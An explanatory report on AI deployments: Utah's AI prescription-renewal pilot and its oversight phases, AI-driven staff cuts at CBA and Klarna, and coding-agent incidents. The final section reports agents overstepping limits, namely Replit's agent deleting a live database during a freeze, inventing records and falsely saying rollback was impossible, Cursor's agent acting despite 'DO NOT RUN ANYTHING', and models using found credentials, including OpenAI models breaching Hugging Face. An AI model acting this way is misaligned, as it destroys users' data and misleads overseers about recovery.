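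The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, the state could reasonably argue that a human prescriber might have scored no higher than 91 percent, and that Legion's target may be unrealistic.

But the reviewers judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer and the AI's questions did not bring it up, the reviewer would probably have approved the renewal too. Yesil argues that high agreement shows the AI followed the protocol, not that its renewals prevent harm over time. Testing for that would require following patients for months and recording what happened to them.

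The state's evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the pilot, mentions no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the cases in which its AI and its doctors disagreed, and put none above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office concluded that these were unlikely to harm ordinary users.

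Because most of this evidence comes from the company, the state has started an independent evaluation. The state's slides list the evaluation as under way and give no findings. Yesil's October article still relied on the 91 and 97 percent figures from May.

Doctronic may also change the system before anyone has finished evaluating it. Adam Oskowitz, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found it overcautious. That would save some patients an unnecessary appointment. But a less cautious AI would approve cases that the current one passes to doctors, and the phase-one results include no automatic approvals of such cases. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, has warned of such "scope creep", in which a company changes a product substantially after approval and faces less scrutiny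 than it did at first. The state could restart the count of 250 patients after any major change. For now, the state says it is in no hurry to make the system less cautious.

### What 250 cases without a serious error can show

The AI may still make serious errors even if phase one ends without one. If a fraction p of renewals contain a serious error, the chance of finding none in n renewals is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. That makes 3/n the approximate 95 percent upper limit on the true error rate after n renewals without a serious error, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

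| Cases without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be far lower. Still, 250 cases without a serious error are too few to distinguish an AI that makes one such error in 100 renewals from one that makes one in 100,000. The second phase narrows the range considerably, but an AI that makes one serious error per 1,000 renewals would have a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 without one.

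The calculation also makes two unsafe assumptions, that later renewals will resemble the early ones and that reviewers recognize every error. If most of the early patients want allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs, the results will provide little evidence about blood thinners. Even if ten of the 250 take a blood thinner and all ten renewals are fine, the true error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 26 percent. (For very small samples, the exact formula gives a somewhat lower limit than the rule of three.) This is the best argument for counting renewals separately for each class of drug, or at least for continuing to require a doctor's approval for the most dangerous drugs until the AI has handled enough of them.

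Doctors also renew drugs that they should have stopped, so it would be unreasonable to expect Doctronic to make no errors. Utah would need to know how often doctors do this in ordinary practice before it could decide what error rate is acceptable, and it has not set one for Doctronic.

### Reviewing a renewal after it has gone out

Doctors read as many renewals for each patient in phase two as in phase one, but they read them later. In phase one, the doctor is what Baum and Laux call a gate, because nothing reaches the pharmacy without approval. In phase two, the patient may already have the pills when the doctor opens the case.

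The harm from a wrong renewal depends on the drug and on how soon the doctor catches the error. If a reviewer finds a wrongly renewed cholesterol drug the next morning and phones the patient, one extra tablet will probably have done no harm. A patient with internal bleeding who takes a blood thinner for another day may end up in hospital. The contract sets no deadline for reviews in phase two. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says only that they will happen "soon after" the AI issues the prescription. A deadline of a few hours for the riskiest drugs would keep much of the protection of phase one.

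In phase three, doctors never see most renewals. Suppose that one renewal in 1,000 is wrong and that reviewers recognize every wrong one they read. The table shows how long they would take, on average, to find the first.

| What doctors review | Renewals until a doctor sees a wrong one | Wrong renewals sent out by then |
|---|---|---|
| All, before they go out | 1,000 | 0 |
| All, afterwards | 1,000 | 1 |
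| 10 percent, afterwards | 10,000 | 10 |
| 5 percent, afterwards | 20,000 | 20 |

With a 10 percent sample, each renewal has a one in 10,000 chance of being both wrong and sampled. After 10,000 renewals, there is still a 37 percent chance that the reviewers have seen no wrong ones. To be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one, they would have to wait for about 30,000 renewals.

If reviewers read one renewal in ten, an average of ten wrong renewals go out for each one they see, whatever the error rate. The error rate only changes how long it takes them to see one. At 0.1 percent, it would take about 10,000 renewals, and if a faulty update raised the rate to 2 percent, it would take about 500. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover that an AI has suddenly got much worse, but a poor way to discover a rare and dangerous mistake.

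Doctronic can also learn of problems from pharmacists and patients, and its software checks every conversation for signs of danger. But patients often cannot tell that a renewal was a mistake, and a second AI may miss the same mistakes as the first. Under the contract, doctors review 5 to 10 percent of all renewals. A better sampling plan would have them review every renewal of the riskiest drugs and very few of those for vitamins.

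A complete outage would be easier to deal with than an unnoticed fault, which is the greater danger, as it was in breast screening. Suppose that Doctronic receives 1,000 requests a day in phase three. Doctors would handle the 280 that the AI passes on and review another 36 to 72. If the AI went down, they would face all 1,000, about three times their usual work. Most patients could wait a day or two, and Utah already allows pharmacists to dispense an emergency refill of most drugs, usually for 30 days, without a doctor's approval. Doctronic also told the state that its network included more than 100 doctors in Utah.

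### The licensing board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the immediate suspension of the pilot. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without that judgment, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

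Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gave Perrone the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. Smith often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) at the launch that clinical decisions made without proper doctor oversight put patients at risk.

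The state refused the next day. Mark Steinagel, who directs professional licensing, and Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They added that the state received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot at any time.

Their reply is a good reason not to suspend phase one, but it does not apply to the later phases. The board was worried about renewals made without a doctor's judgment, and those begin in phase two. The state will then need evidence that the AI can renew prescriptions safely without a doctor approving them first.

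Some supporters of the pilot attribute the opposition to money. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes AI, told Perrone that whoever goes first will meet resistance from economic interests. Doctors and Doctronic both have income at stake, but that doesn't affect whether a chatbot will miss a patient's ulcer.

Relations between the office and the board have since improved. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that the two had set up a joint working group. In its slides, the state also asks the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots. Utah's program covered four companies by October (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Yesil reports that one of them, Nolla Health, is moving into first prescriptions for acne. The state is giving AI systems wider tasks before its first renewal pilot has shown how the AI performs without a doctor's approval.

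### Which drugs the AI may renew

The state did respond to the objections about particular drugs. Before the launch, Utah doctors and pharmacists reviewed the list and persuaded the state to remove several. In May 2026 the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and similar drugs. Perrone reports that a heart-rhythm drug had been removed by July.

The office also proposed new rules for drugs that stayed on it:

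- **Blood thinners:** Before each renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, planned operations and painkillers that raise the risk of bleeding. A single "yes" would send the patient to a doctor. Patients would also need recent laboratory results, a visit to a doctor after about 90 days and a doctor's review twice a year after that.
- **Steroids:** The AI could not renew short courses by itself. Long-term users of prednisone would see a doctor after 60 days and then every three months.
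- **Chlorthalidone (a blood pressure drug):** The patient would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a visit to a doctor after 90 days.

These rules are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the office's statement that the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory tests. They also leave out ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug on the contract's list.

The main difficulty is that pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not test results, new diagnoses or a doctor's notes. If a hospital stopped a drug last week, the prescription may still look active. The AI office acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

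The office still decided not to require access to a patient's full medical record. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their record or accept a free appointment with a doctor, and note the reason if they decline. The office argued that human prescribers often work with little information too, since busy clinics approve refill requests in batches and telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met. It also estimated that 22 percent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, so requiring the full record would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

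That comparison is fair, but it sets a low standard for an AI that could repeat one mistake many times, like the software in Waymo's cars.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice provision and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. If Doctronic has to pay for the harm its AI causes, it has a stronger reason to keep enough doctors to catch mistakes.

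### The harm from late refills

Leaving the old system alone can also harm patients. A patient who runs out of blood pressure pills and cannot get an appointment for weeks may have a stroke that the pills would have prevented. The AI office cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable health spending.

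Only part of this harm comes from slow renewals. People also forget their pills, cannot afford them or dislike the side effects. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributed about 30 percent of the problem to "friction" in getting a prescription, but he included the price of medicines, which an AI that renews prescriptions does not lower. The state acknowledged in its status report that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most of the measurements for later phases. Users had praised the service's round-the-clock availability and its support for several languages.

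The argument about late refills strongly supports letting people renew prescriptions online, but its support for removing the doctor is weaker. In phase one, patients already avoid the wait for an appointment, and a doctor only has to read a case that the AI has prepared. Very few patients will miss a dose if the review adds an hour, but some will if it adds three days.

Removing the doctor would mainly save labour, which matters in a state where most counties are short of primary care doctors. Oskowitz told Perrone that AI could eventually let each doctor manage thousands more patients. To judge whether the saving is worth the risk, the state needs to know how long the doctor's review takes and how often it delays a refill. But the contract makes the time from a patient's request to the pharmacy a benchmark only in phase three, after doctors have stopped approving renewals in advance.

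## Customer service: cutting staff while the AI system is still being tried

Utah's contract keeps a doctor reviewing every AI renewal for the first 1,250 patients. A company that uses AI to answer its customers usually has no such obligation, and can cut staff as soon as its managers expect the system to reduce the work. Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) announced cuts within about two months of switching its system on, and withdrew them in August 2025. The usual account of a similar, well-known reversal at the Swedish payments company Klarna is wrong.

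### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In June 2025 CBA put an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiry line. The bot works out what callers want and passes them to a suitable specialist where necessary, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. MPA's *Brokers raise AI concerns as Commonwealth Bank wields the axe* reports that the bot also checks callers' identities and handles balance enquiries, and that it had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

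In July CBA told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because of the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. But union members who worked on the phones described rising call numbers, offers of overtime, and team leaders told to answer calls themselves, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*. The union says it took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because CBA repeatedly refused to be open about call volumes.

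CBA reversed the 45 cuts in August. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reports that the reversal followed a three-week review. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologized to the staff, who could stay, move to another job in the bank or leave with a payment. *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025), which relays a report in the Australian Financial Review, adds that the bank admitted it had underestimated how many staff it needed and that workloads had risen. The union said managers also admitted that they hadn't properly considered that the increase in calls would last for months.

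In its statement to Information Age, the bank did not concede that the bot had failed to reduce calls. Both sides may have been right about the calls. Suppose staff used to answer 50,000 calls a week (the numbers here are invented). The bot takes over 2,000 of them, but customers start making 4,000 more, so staff now answer 52,000. Without the bot they would be answering 54,000, so it has reduced their work even though they are busier than before.

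Even if calls had not risen, removing 2,000 a week would not by itself justify cutting 45 jobs. If each employee spends 30 hours a week on the phone, 45 people provide 1,350 hours, so each of the 2,000 calls would have to take about 40 minutes, and few balance enquiries take that long. The bot probably also shortened other calls by checking identities first, and the bank may have counted the time saved.

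The planned saving was also small compared with normal changes in demand. Information Age puts CBA's contact centre staff at 2,400, so the 45 jobs were just under 2 percent of the total. If calls across the contact centre rose by 2 percent, the bank would need those 45 people again.

The union and the bank also disagreed about motive. In the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, national secretary Julia Angrisano accuses CBA of using AI as a cover for cutting secure jobs. The reversal doesn't show who is right, because CBA could have ended up short of staff whether it sincerely overestimated its bot or wanted an excuse for the cuts.

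CBA recovered easily because it reversed the cuts within weeks, apparently before most of the 45 staff had left, so it didn't have to recruit or train anyone. But the warning came from the staff answering the phones, and the bank acted on it only after a union and a tribunal became involved.

### What happened at Klarna

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its new chatbot, built with OpenAI, was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents (Fortune, 2024). Klarna's customer service agents worked for outside suppliers rather than Klarna itself. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna normally needed about 3,000 of these agents and now needed a little over 2,000. Klarna had also announced a $40 million gain, the difference between what it had budgeted for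 these suppliers and what it now expected to pay them.

Klarna had used a kind of staged handover. It first gave agents an AI assistant, and then let the chatbot deal with customers alone. Customers could still ask for a person.

Klarna's own workforce also shrank, mainly for reasons other than the chatbot. It laid off about 800 people in 2022, none of them customer service agents, because investors had become less willing to fund losses. In late 2023 it largely stopped hiring and let its workforce shrink as people left. Munis (2026) reports in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* that the company went from more than 7,000 employees in 2022 to fewer than 3,000.

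In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had cut human support too deeply and was hiring again for premium service, according to Perspective AI's *Klarna AI Customer Service* (2026). He said the focus on cost had lowered quality. Many people concluded that Klarna had given up on AI and rehired its old staff. Information Age, for instance, wrote in its article about CBA that Klarna had "rehired some of its human customer service staff".

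But Klarna kept the chatbot and gave it more work, adding the new human agents alongside it. By November 2025 its AI was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, according to Resultsense (2025). Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* describes a plan for people to serve VIP customers while AI answers the easy questions, with Klarna recruiting some agents from its own customers to log in when needed.

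These agents don't seem to have joined Klarna's payroll. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* describes customer service as outsourced, and lists no temporary employees and no employees without guaranteed hours. Klarna's workforce fell from 3,422 to 2,795 during the year. Because 740 employees left and the total fell by only 627, Klarna must have hired some people, but far too few to restore the old workforce.

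Klarna's spending also fits a partial correction better than a return to human service. It spent $53 million on customer service and operations in the third quarter of 2025, 20 percent more than the $44 million it spent a year earlier. The value of goods sold through Klarna grew at about the same rate over 2025 as a whole, after adjusting for currency changes and the sale of a business, so the cost of service relative to sales stayed roughly level. That cost had fallen sharply in earlier years. Finextra reports that customer service cost 40 percent less per transaction in early 2025 than two years before.

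In late 2026 Klarna is still expanding its use of AI. *From returns to restaurant bookings* (Klarna, 2026) describes an assistant, announced on 17 November, that customers can message on WhatsApp or iMessage to find and buy products. The same day Klarna (2026) reported 122 million active customers and quarterly revenue of $1.009 billion, up 12 percent in a year, but a net loss of $65 million. Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, without layoffs.

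### When the system works but the forecast is wrong

The voice bot at CBA may have worked as intended, but the bank misjudged how much work would be left for people. This kind of mistake is a forecast failure. In a system failure, the AI gives wrong answers or stops working, as the trading software did at Knight Capital.

A company should switch off a faulty chatbot, but it should keep the system running if the failure was in the forecast, because switching it off would make the problem worse. If CBA had switched off its voice bot in August 2025, more calls would have gone to staff who were already working overtime.

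Klarna's case is harder to classify. In 2024 Siemiatkowski told CBS News that customers were as satisfied with the chatbot as with human agents, and that 25 percent fewer came back with the same problem, but a year later he was worried about quality. A good average can hide this kind of problem, because the score barely changes if 5 percent of customers have a complicated dispute and get much worse help than before. Klarna seems to have misjudged how many customers would need a skilled person, which is closer to a forecasting error than to a fault in the chatbot.

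Managers can easily misjudge how many staff they will need if they count conversations instead of hours. At Klarna the chatbot took two-thirds of chats, but the company's need for agents fell by only about a quarter. Some of those agents presumably answered phone calls or emails, and the chats the AI handled were probably shorter than average. Suppose half of all enquiries take three minutes and half take 12. An AI that answers all the short ones handles 50 percent of enquiries but saves only 20 percent of the working time. A company that cut half of its staff on that basis would be badly short of people, even if the AI never made a mistake.

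CBA would not have foreseen the problem by using shadow mode either, because shadow mode cannot show how many people will call in three months. To find out, the bank would have had to run the bot live with all its staff in place and count the hours they still spent on calls.

### Why rehiring takes weeks or months

Knight Capital needed to act within minutes, and its losses stopped once it had disconnected its software. A company that has cut too many customer service staff can't fix the problem in one step. It has to notice the shortage, get approval to hire, find people and train them, while customers keep writing in.

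Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 100 agents who each answer 250 enquiries a week. It expects an AI to take over 20 percent of the 25,000 weekly enquiries and lets 20 agents go, but the AI takes over only 10 percent. The remaining 80 agents can answer 20,000 enquiries a week but receive 22,500.

| Weeks after the cut | What happens | Unanswered enquiries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The monthly figures reveal the shortage | 10,000 |
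| 10 | The company has recruited 20 people and starts training them | 25,000 |
| 14 | The recruits start work | 35,000 |
| 28 | The team clears the last of the backlog | None |

The company expected to need 80 agents but needs 90. Hiring ten more would let the team keep up with new enquiries, but the backlog would stay at 35,000. To clear it, the company needs 20 more agents for another 14 weeks. Recovery could take longer in practice, because experienced agents have to spend time training the recruits and impatient customers write in twice. On a phone line, callers hang up and try again, so the number of calls grows even if the number of problems stays the same.

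Overtime can hide the shortage at first. If the 80 agents each work 10 percent longer, the backlog grows by only 500 a week instead of 2,500, and a manager who looks only at the backlog may see little wrong after a month. At CBA, the overtime and the team leaders answering calls were therefore better early warnings than a long queue would have been. Neither can continue indefinitely, because tired agents leave and team leaders who answer calls aren't doing their own jobs.

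New recruits also lack the old staff's knowledge. According to the union, some of the 45 people at CBA had worked there for decades, so they would know about old products and unusual cases that nobody had written down. The AI makes this knowledge harder to replace. CBA told iTnews that automating simple queries let its teams concentrate on complex ones that "need empathy and experience". Beginners used to gain some of that experience on simple queries, much as new radiologists did under double reading, so recruits now need more training first.

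Klarna had two advantages if it needed to recover from a chatbot outage. It still had more than 2,000 outsourced agents in 2024, so an outage would have given them roughly 30 percent more work. That extra work could still have caused long waits at busy times, as it did for Waymo's cars in San Francisco, but the agents already knew the job. Suppliers may also be able to move trained staff between clients faster than a bank can recruit, unless those staff have already moved to another client.

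Letting staff leave without replacing them gives a company another way to correct a bad forecast. Klarna loses about 20 percent of its employees a year. If it replaced nobody, it would fall from 3,000 to below 2,000 in about two years. Its target date is 2030, so it can replace about half of those who leave, and more if it runs short. But the company does not choose who leaves, and the people with the most useful knowledge may go first.

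### Cuts that have held

Companies probably reverse staff cuts less often than the well-known cases suggest, because reversals are more newsworthy than cuts that cause no trouble. Even Klarna's reduction mostly lasted. It hired some people for premium service, but its AI took on more of the work and its own workforce continued to shrink.

ANZ, another of Australia's four largest banks, has cut far more jobs than CBA tried to cut in 2025. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reports that 3,500 employees left ANZ in the year to September 2026, while the bank's profit rose 23 percent to A$7.27 billion. ANZ had not reversed the cuts when it reported its results in November.

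That is evidence that a large bank can cut staff and remain profitable, but it is weak evidence about AI in customer service. The Queenslander does not link ANZ's cuts to a particular AI system. Ed Husic, the MP who chairs the banking committee, says the banks are moving Australian jobs overseas. If he is right, people may still be doing some of the work. Profit is also a poor measure of service, because lower wage costs raise it at once, while customers who wait too long may take years to change banks. Waiting times and repeat calls from before and after the cuts would be much better evidence.

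CBA has kept cutting jobs and automating. The Queenslander reported that the bank expected to have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of 2026. In the bank's newer contact centre design, a central AI agent interprets what each customer wants and decides where to send the request, according to TelcoNews Australia. If that agent misunderstands customers, it could misdirect them on every channel it serves, and the bank would need people who can sort requests by hand.

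## Software agents with access to live systems: Replit and Amazon

Coding agents write software and run commands on the developer's computer. One can delete a company's live database in seconds, whereas CBA had weeks to notice that its staff could not keep up with the phones. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose customers build apps by describing them in plain language, deleted one customer's live data. In December 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was involved in a 13-hour outage.

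### What a developer's permissions allow

A developer's computer usually has project files, a terminal for typing commands, and saved passwords or keys for other systems. An agent that runs under the developer's account can normally use all of these. If the developer has permission to delete the customer table, the agent does too, and the database can't distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's.

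Suppose a developer at the refund shop wants to delete some old test orders, and an AI tool writes a command that would delete every order from last year. If the tool only suggests code, the developer can catch the mistake before running the command. An agent with the developer's permissions may run the command itself, deleting the orders before anyone has read it.

This matters more when no one can reverse the action. Developers keep most code in version control, which stores every earlier version, so they can easily undo a bad edit. A deleted database can be restored only if a copy exists somewhere else. A kill switch can't reverse a bad edit or a deletion because, as The Stack points out, stopping or restarting an agent does not undo what it has already done.

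### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community and events business for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was publicly documenting his attempt to build an app with Replit's agent. According to Tom's Hardware, he still seemed positive about it on the eighth day, despite complaints about invented data and unwanted changes. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live database.

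Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was to change nothing without his approval. Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data* (2026) reports that the deleted records covered more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent had also created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Both statements were false. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation already described the rollback feature as reversing database changes as well as code edits.

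The false answer could have done more damage than the deletion. A customer who believed it might have started rebuilding the records by hand or kept working without restoring them. Replit's rollback discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, so the longer a customer works before restoring, the more new data they lose. Someone who knows how the backups work should therefore check what is recoverable, whatever the agent says about the damage.

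Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and called the deletion unacceptable. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the company responded with automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which customers can discuss changes with the agent without risking the live app.

Separate databases are the most important of these changes. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, which the model processes along with the rest of the conversation and may fail to follow. Other software enforces permissions, however. An agent without a password for the live database can't delete the customers' records, even if it ignores every instruction.

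A planning mode also has to be enforced to work. In December 2025 a developer using Plan Mode in Cursor, another programming tool, wrote "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in the prompt. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then deleted about 70 files and stopped tests running on two other machines. A member of Cursor's team confirmed that the mode had a critical bug, according to Adversa AI.

### Copies beyond the agent's reach

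Adversa AI collected nine cases from June 2025 to July 2026 in which a coding agent destroyed data. The owners recovered everything in three cases, part of it in two and nothing in four. Adversa AI sells software that monitors agents, so it has an interest in alarming cases. Nine published accidents also can't be used to estimate how often agents delete data. They are more useful for comparing what happened after the data was lost.

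In one of the nine, from July 2026, a developer gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, broad access to a live database and asked it to fix problems by itself. About ten minutes later the agent ran a command from Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. Prisma needed a scratch database, which it empties before use. The agent gave it the address of the live one, and Prisma emptied every table.

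This time the agent reported the damage accurately and without being asked. The developer restored everything within hours, using backups and help from another AI model. The developer described the project as a low-stakes test, so the quick recovery does not show how a busy company would have coped.

*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes a case from 4 November 2026 that is outside Adversa AI's collection. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted the term's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude got the files back because Dropbox, the storage service, kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them.

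| Case | What the agent deleted | Where other copies were | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A live database | Replit's checkpoints | Yes |
| Google's Antigravity, November 2025 | An entire drive on a photographer's computer | None reported | No |
| Claude Code, December 2025 | A developer's home folder, including family photos | None reported | No |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | The live environment of one service | Backups and files describing how to rebuild it | Yes |
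| Claude Code, July 2026 | Every table in a live database | Backups and other sources | Yes |
| Claude, November 2026 | A syllabus and lecture notes | Dropbox's earlier versions | Yes |

Backups can fail when they are needed. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a television programme's finished season weeks before release, and the backups also failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

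A person watching the screen would rarely have helped. In September 2026, Claude Code deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or more than 460 a second, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The developer had told it to change only a test copy, but that copy contained a link to the real project, and the agent misread where the test folder ended. Someone who noticed within ten seconds would still have lost thousands of files.

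### Permissions that nobody meant to give

An agent can have wider permissions than its owner thinks. In April 2026 an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. When people on social media suggested that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, the company's founder replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it." Information Age reports that PocketOS's data host later recovered the more recent records.

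The founder's reply is an explanation but only a partial defence, because an agent's access includes any key it can find and use, whether or not anyone intended that. A human employee might come across the same key and leave it alone, so a company may have stored it carelessly for years without trouble.

OpenAI described a more serious case after investigating a 2026 incident in which two of its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems. In a separate test run that day, another model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself a new administrator credential.

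The tests measured whether these models could find and exploit weaknesses, so the models' behaviour is weak evidence of what an agent will do when asked to tidy a database. The leftover key is a more general problem. One agent's careless cleanup gave the next agent wider permissions, and a company that checked only the permissions it had assigned would have missed the change.

### Amazon's 13-hour outage

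In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to GeekWire, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the outages involving AI were "small but entirely foreseeable".

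Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. An AWS spokesperson called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence, according to The Decoder.

The two sides disagree more about how to describe the incident than about what happened. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that Kiro asks for authorization by default but that, according to Amazon, the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said that AI tools received the same permissions as the person using them. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such a change, but these engineers did not.

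In Baum and Laux's terms, the second engineer was a gate, and the broad permissions let the agent bypass it. Amazon is right that a person with that role could also have deleted the environment, and human engineers sometimes choose deleting and rebuilding as an ordinary repair. But a company that gives an agent its user's permissions relies on the agent to know when that repair is a bad idea. This is a good reason to give agents narrower permissions than the people who run them.

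According to Adversa AI, an engineer who was watching understood what was about to happen too late to prevent it. Engineers then rebuilt the service from backups and files describing its setup. Stopping the agent at that point would have saved nothing, so repair presumably took almost all of the 13 hours.

Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which restores the check by a second person. The change is consistent with both Amazon's explanation and that of its critics.

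The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false" and later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. Amazon's statements correct the location but do not establish what the AI tool did.

### The retail outages and the approval rule

In early March 2026, Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week. During the worst one, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a note for a meeting about the outages described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The note also said the company had not yet fully established safeguards for some new uses of AI.

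*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the reference to AI was removed from the document before the meeting, citing the Financial Times, which saw both versions. Managers may have wanted to hide the problem, or someone may have checked the claim and found it wrong.

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If that account is correct, restricting the tool's permissions would not have prevented the outage, because a person made the change. Having a person act on a tool's advice is safer than letting the tool act directly only if that person knows enough to reject bad advice or has time to check it.

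The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. It cited the briefing note by Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who ran the meeting. Amazon says it did not introduce new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the rule already existed, applied to fewer changes, or never took effect. According to Roytburg, CNBC reported a milder plan to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

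### Did the layoffs contribute?

Amazon cut a large number of office jobs in the same months:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | An AWS outage of about 15 hours takes many other companies' services offline |
| Late October 2025 | Amazon announces about 14,000 corporate job cuts |
| Mid-December 2025 | The Kiro outage |
| 28 January 2026 | Amazon confirms another 16,000 corporate job cuts |
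| Early March 2026 | Four serious outages on the shopping site within a week |

The first round cut about 4 percent of Amazon's roughly 350,000 corporate employees, according to DW. The two rounds together cut almost 9 percent. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that software engineers made up a quarter of the 2,300 people laid off in Washington State in the first round, so the cuts reached the people who build and repair software. *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (Hallam, 2026) links the cuts to hiring during the pandemic, though Amazon's chief executive had also predicted that AI would reduce corporate jobs.

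No published evidence shows that the layoffs caused any of these outages. The closest thing to it is testimony from several engineers, who told the Financial Times that their units faced more "Sev2s" (incidents that need a fast response to prevent an outage) each day because of job cuts. Amazon disputes that the cuts led to more outages.

The dates do little to show whether the layoffs contributed to the outages. The January cuts came too late to affect the Kiro outage, and the long AWS outage in October came before both rounds of layoffs. The March outages came about five weeks after the January cuts, which could reflect a link or a coincidence. Layoffs are not needed to explain the Kiro outage, because the engineer's role allowed the change to go ahead without a second approval, however many colleagues were available.

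Amazon could test the engineers' claim with data it must already have, by comparing incidents and repair times before and after the cuts in teams that lost many people and teams that lost few. The comparison would be imperfect, because managers may have cut teams that were already in trouble, but it would be much better evidence than the timing of the cuts and incidents alone.

### More changes for each reviewer

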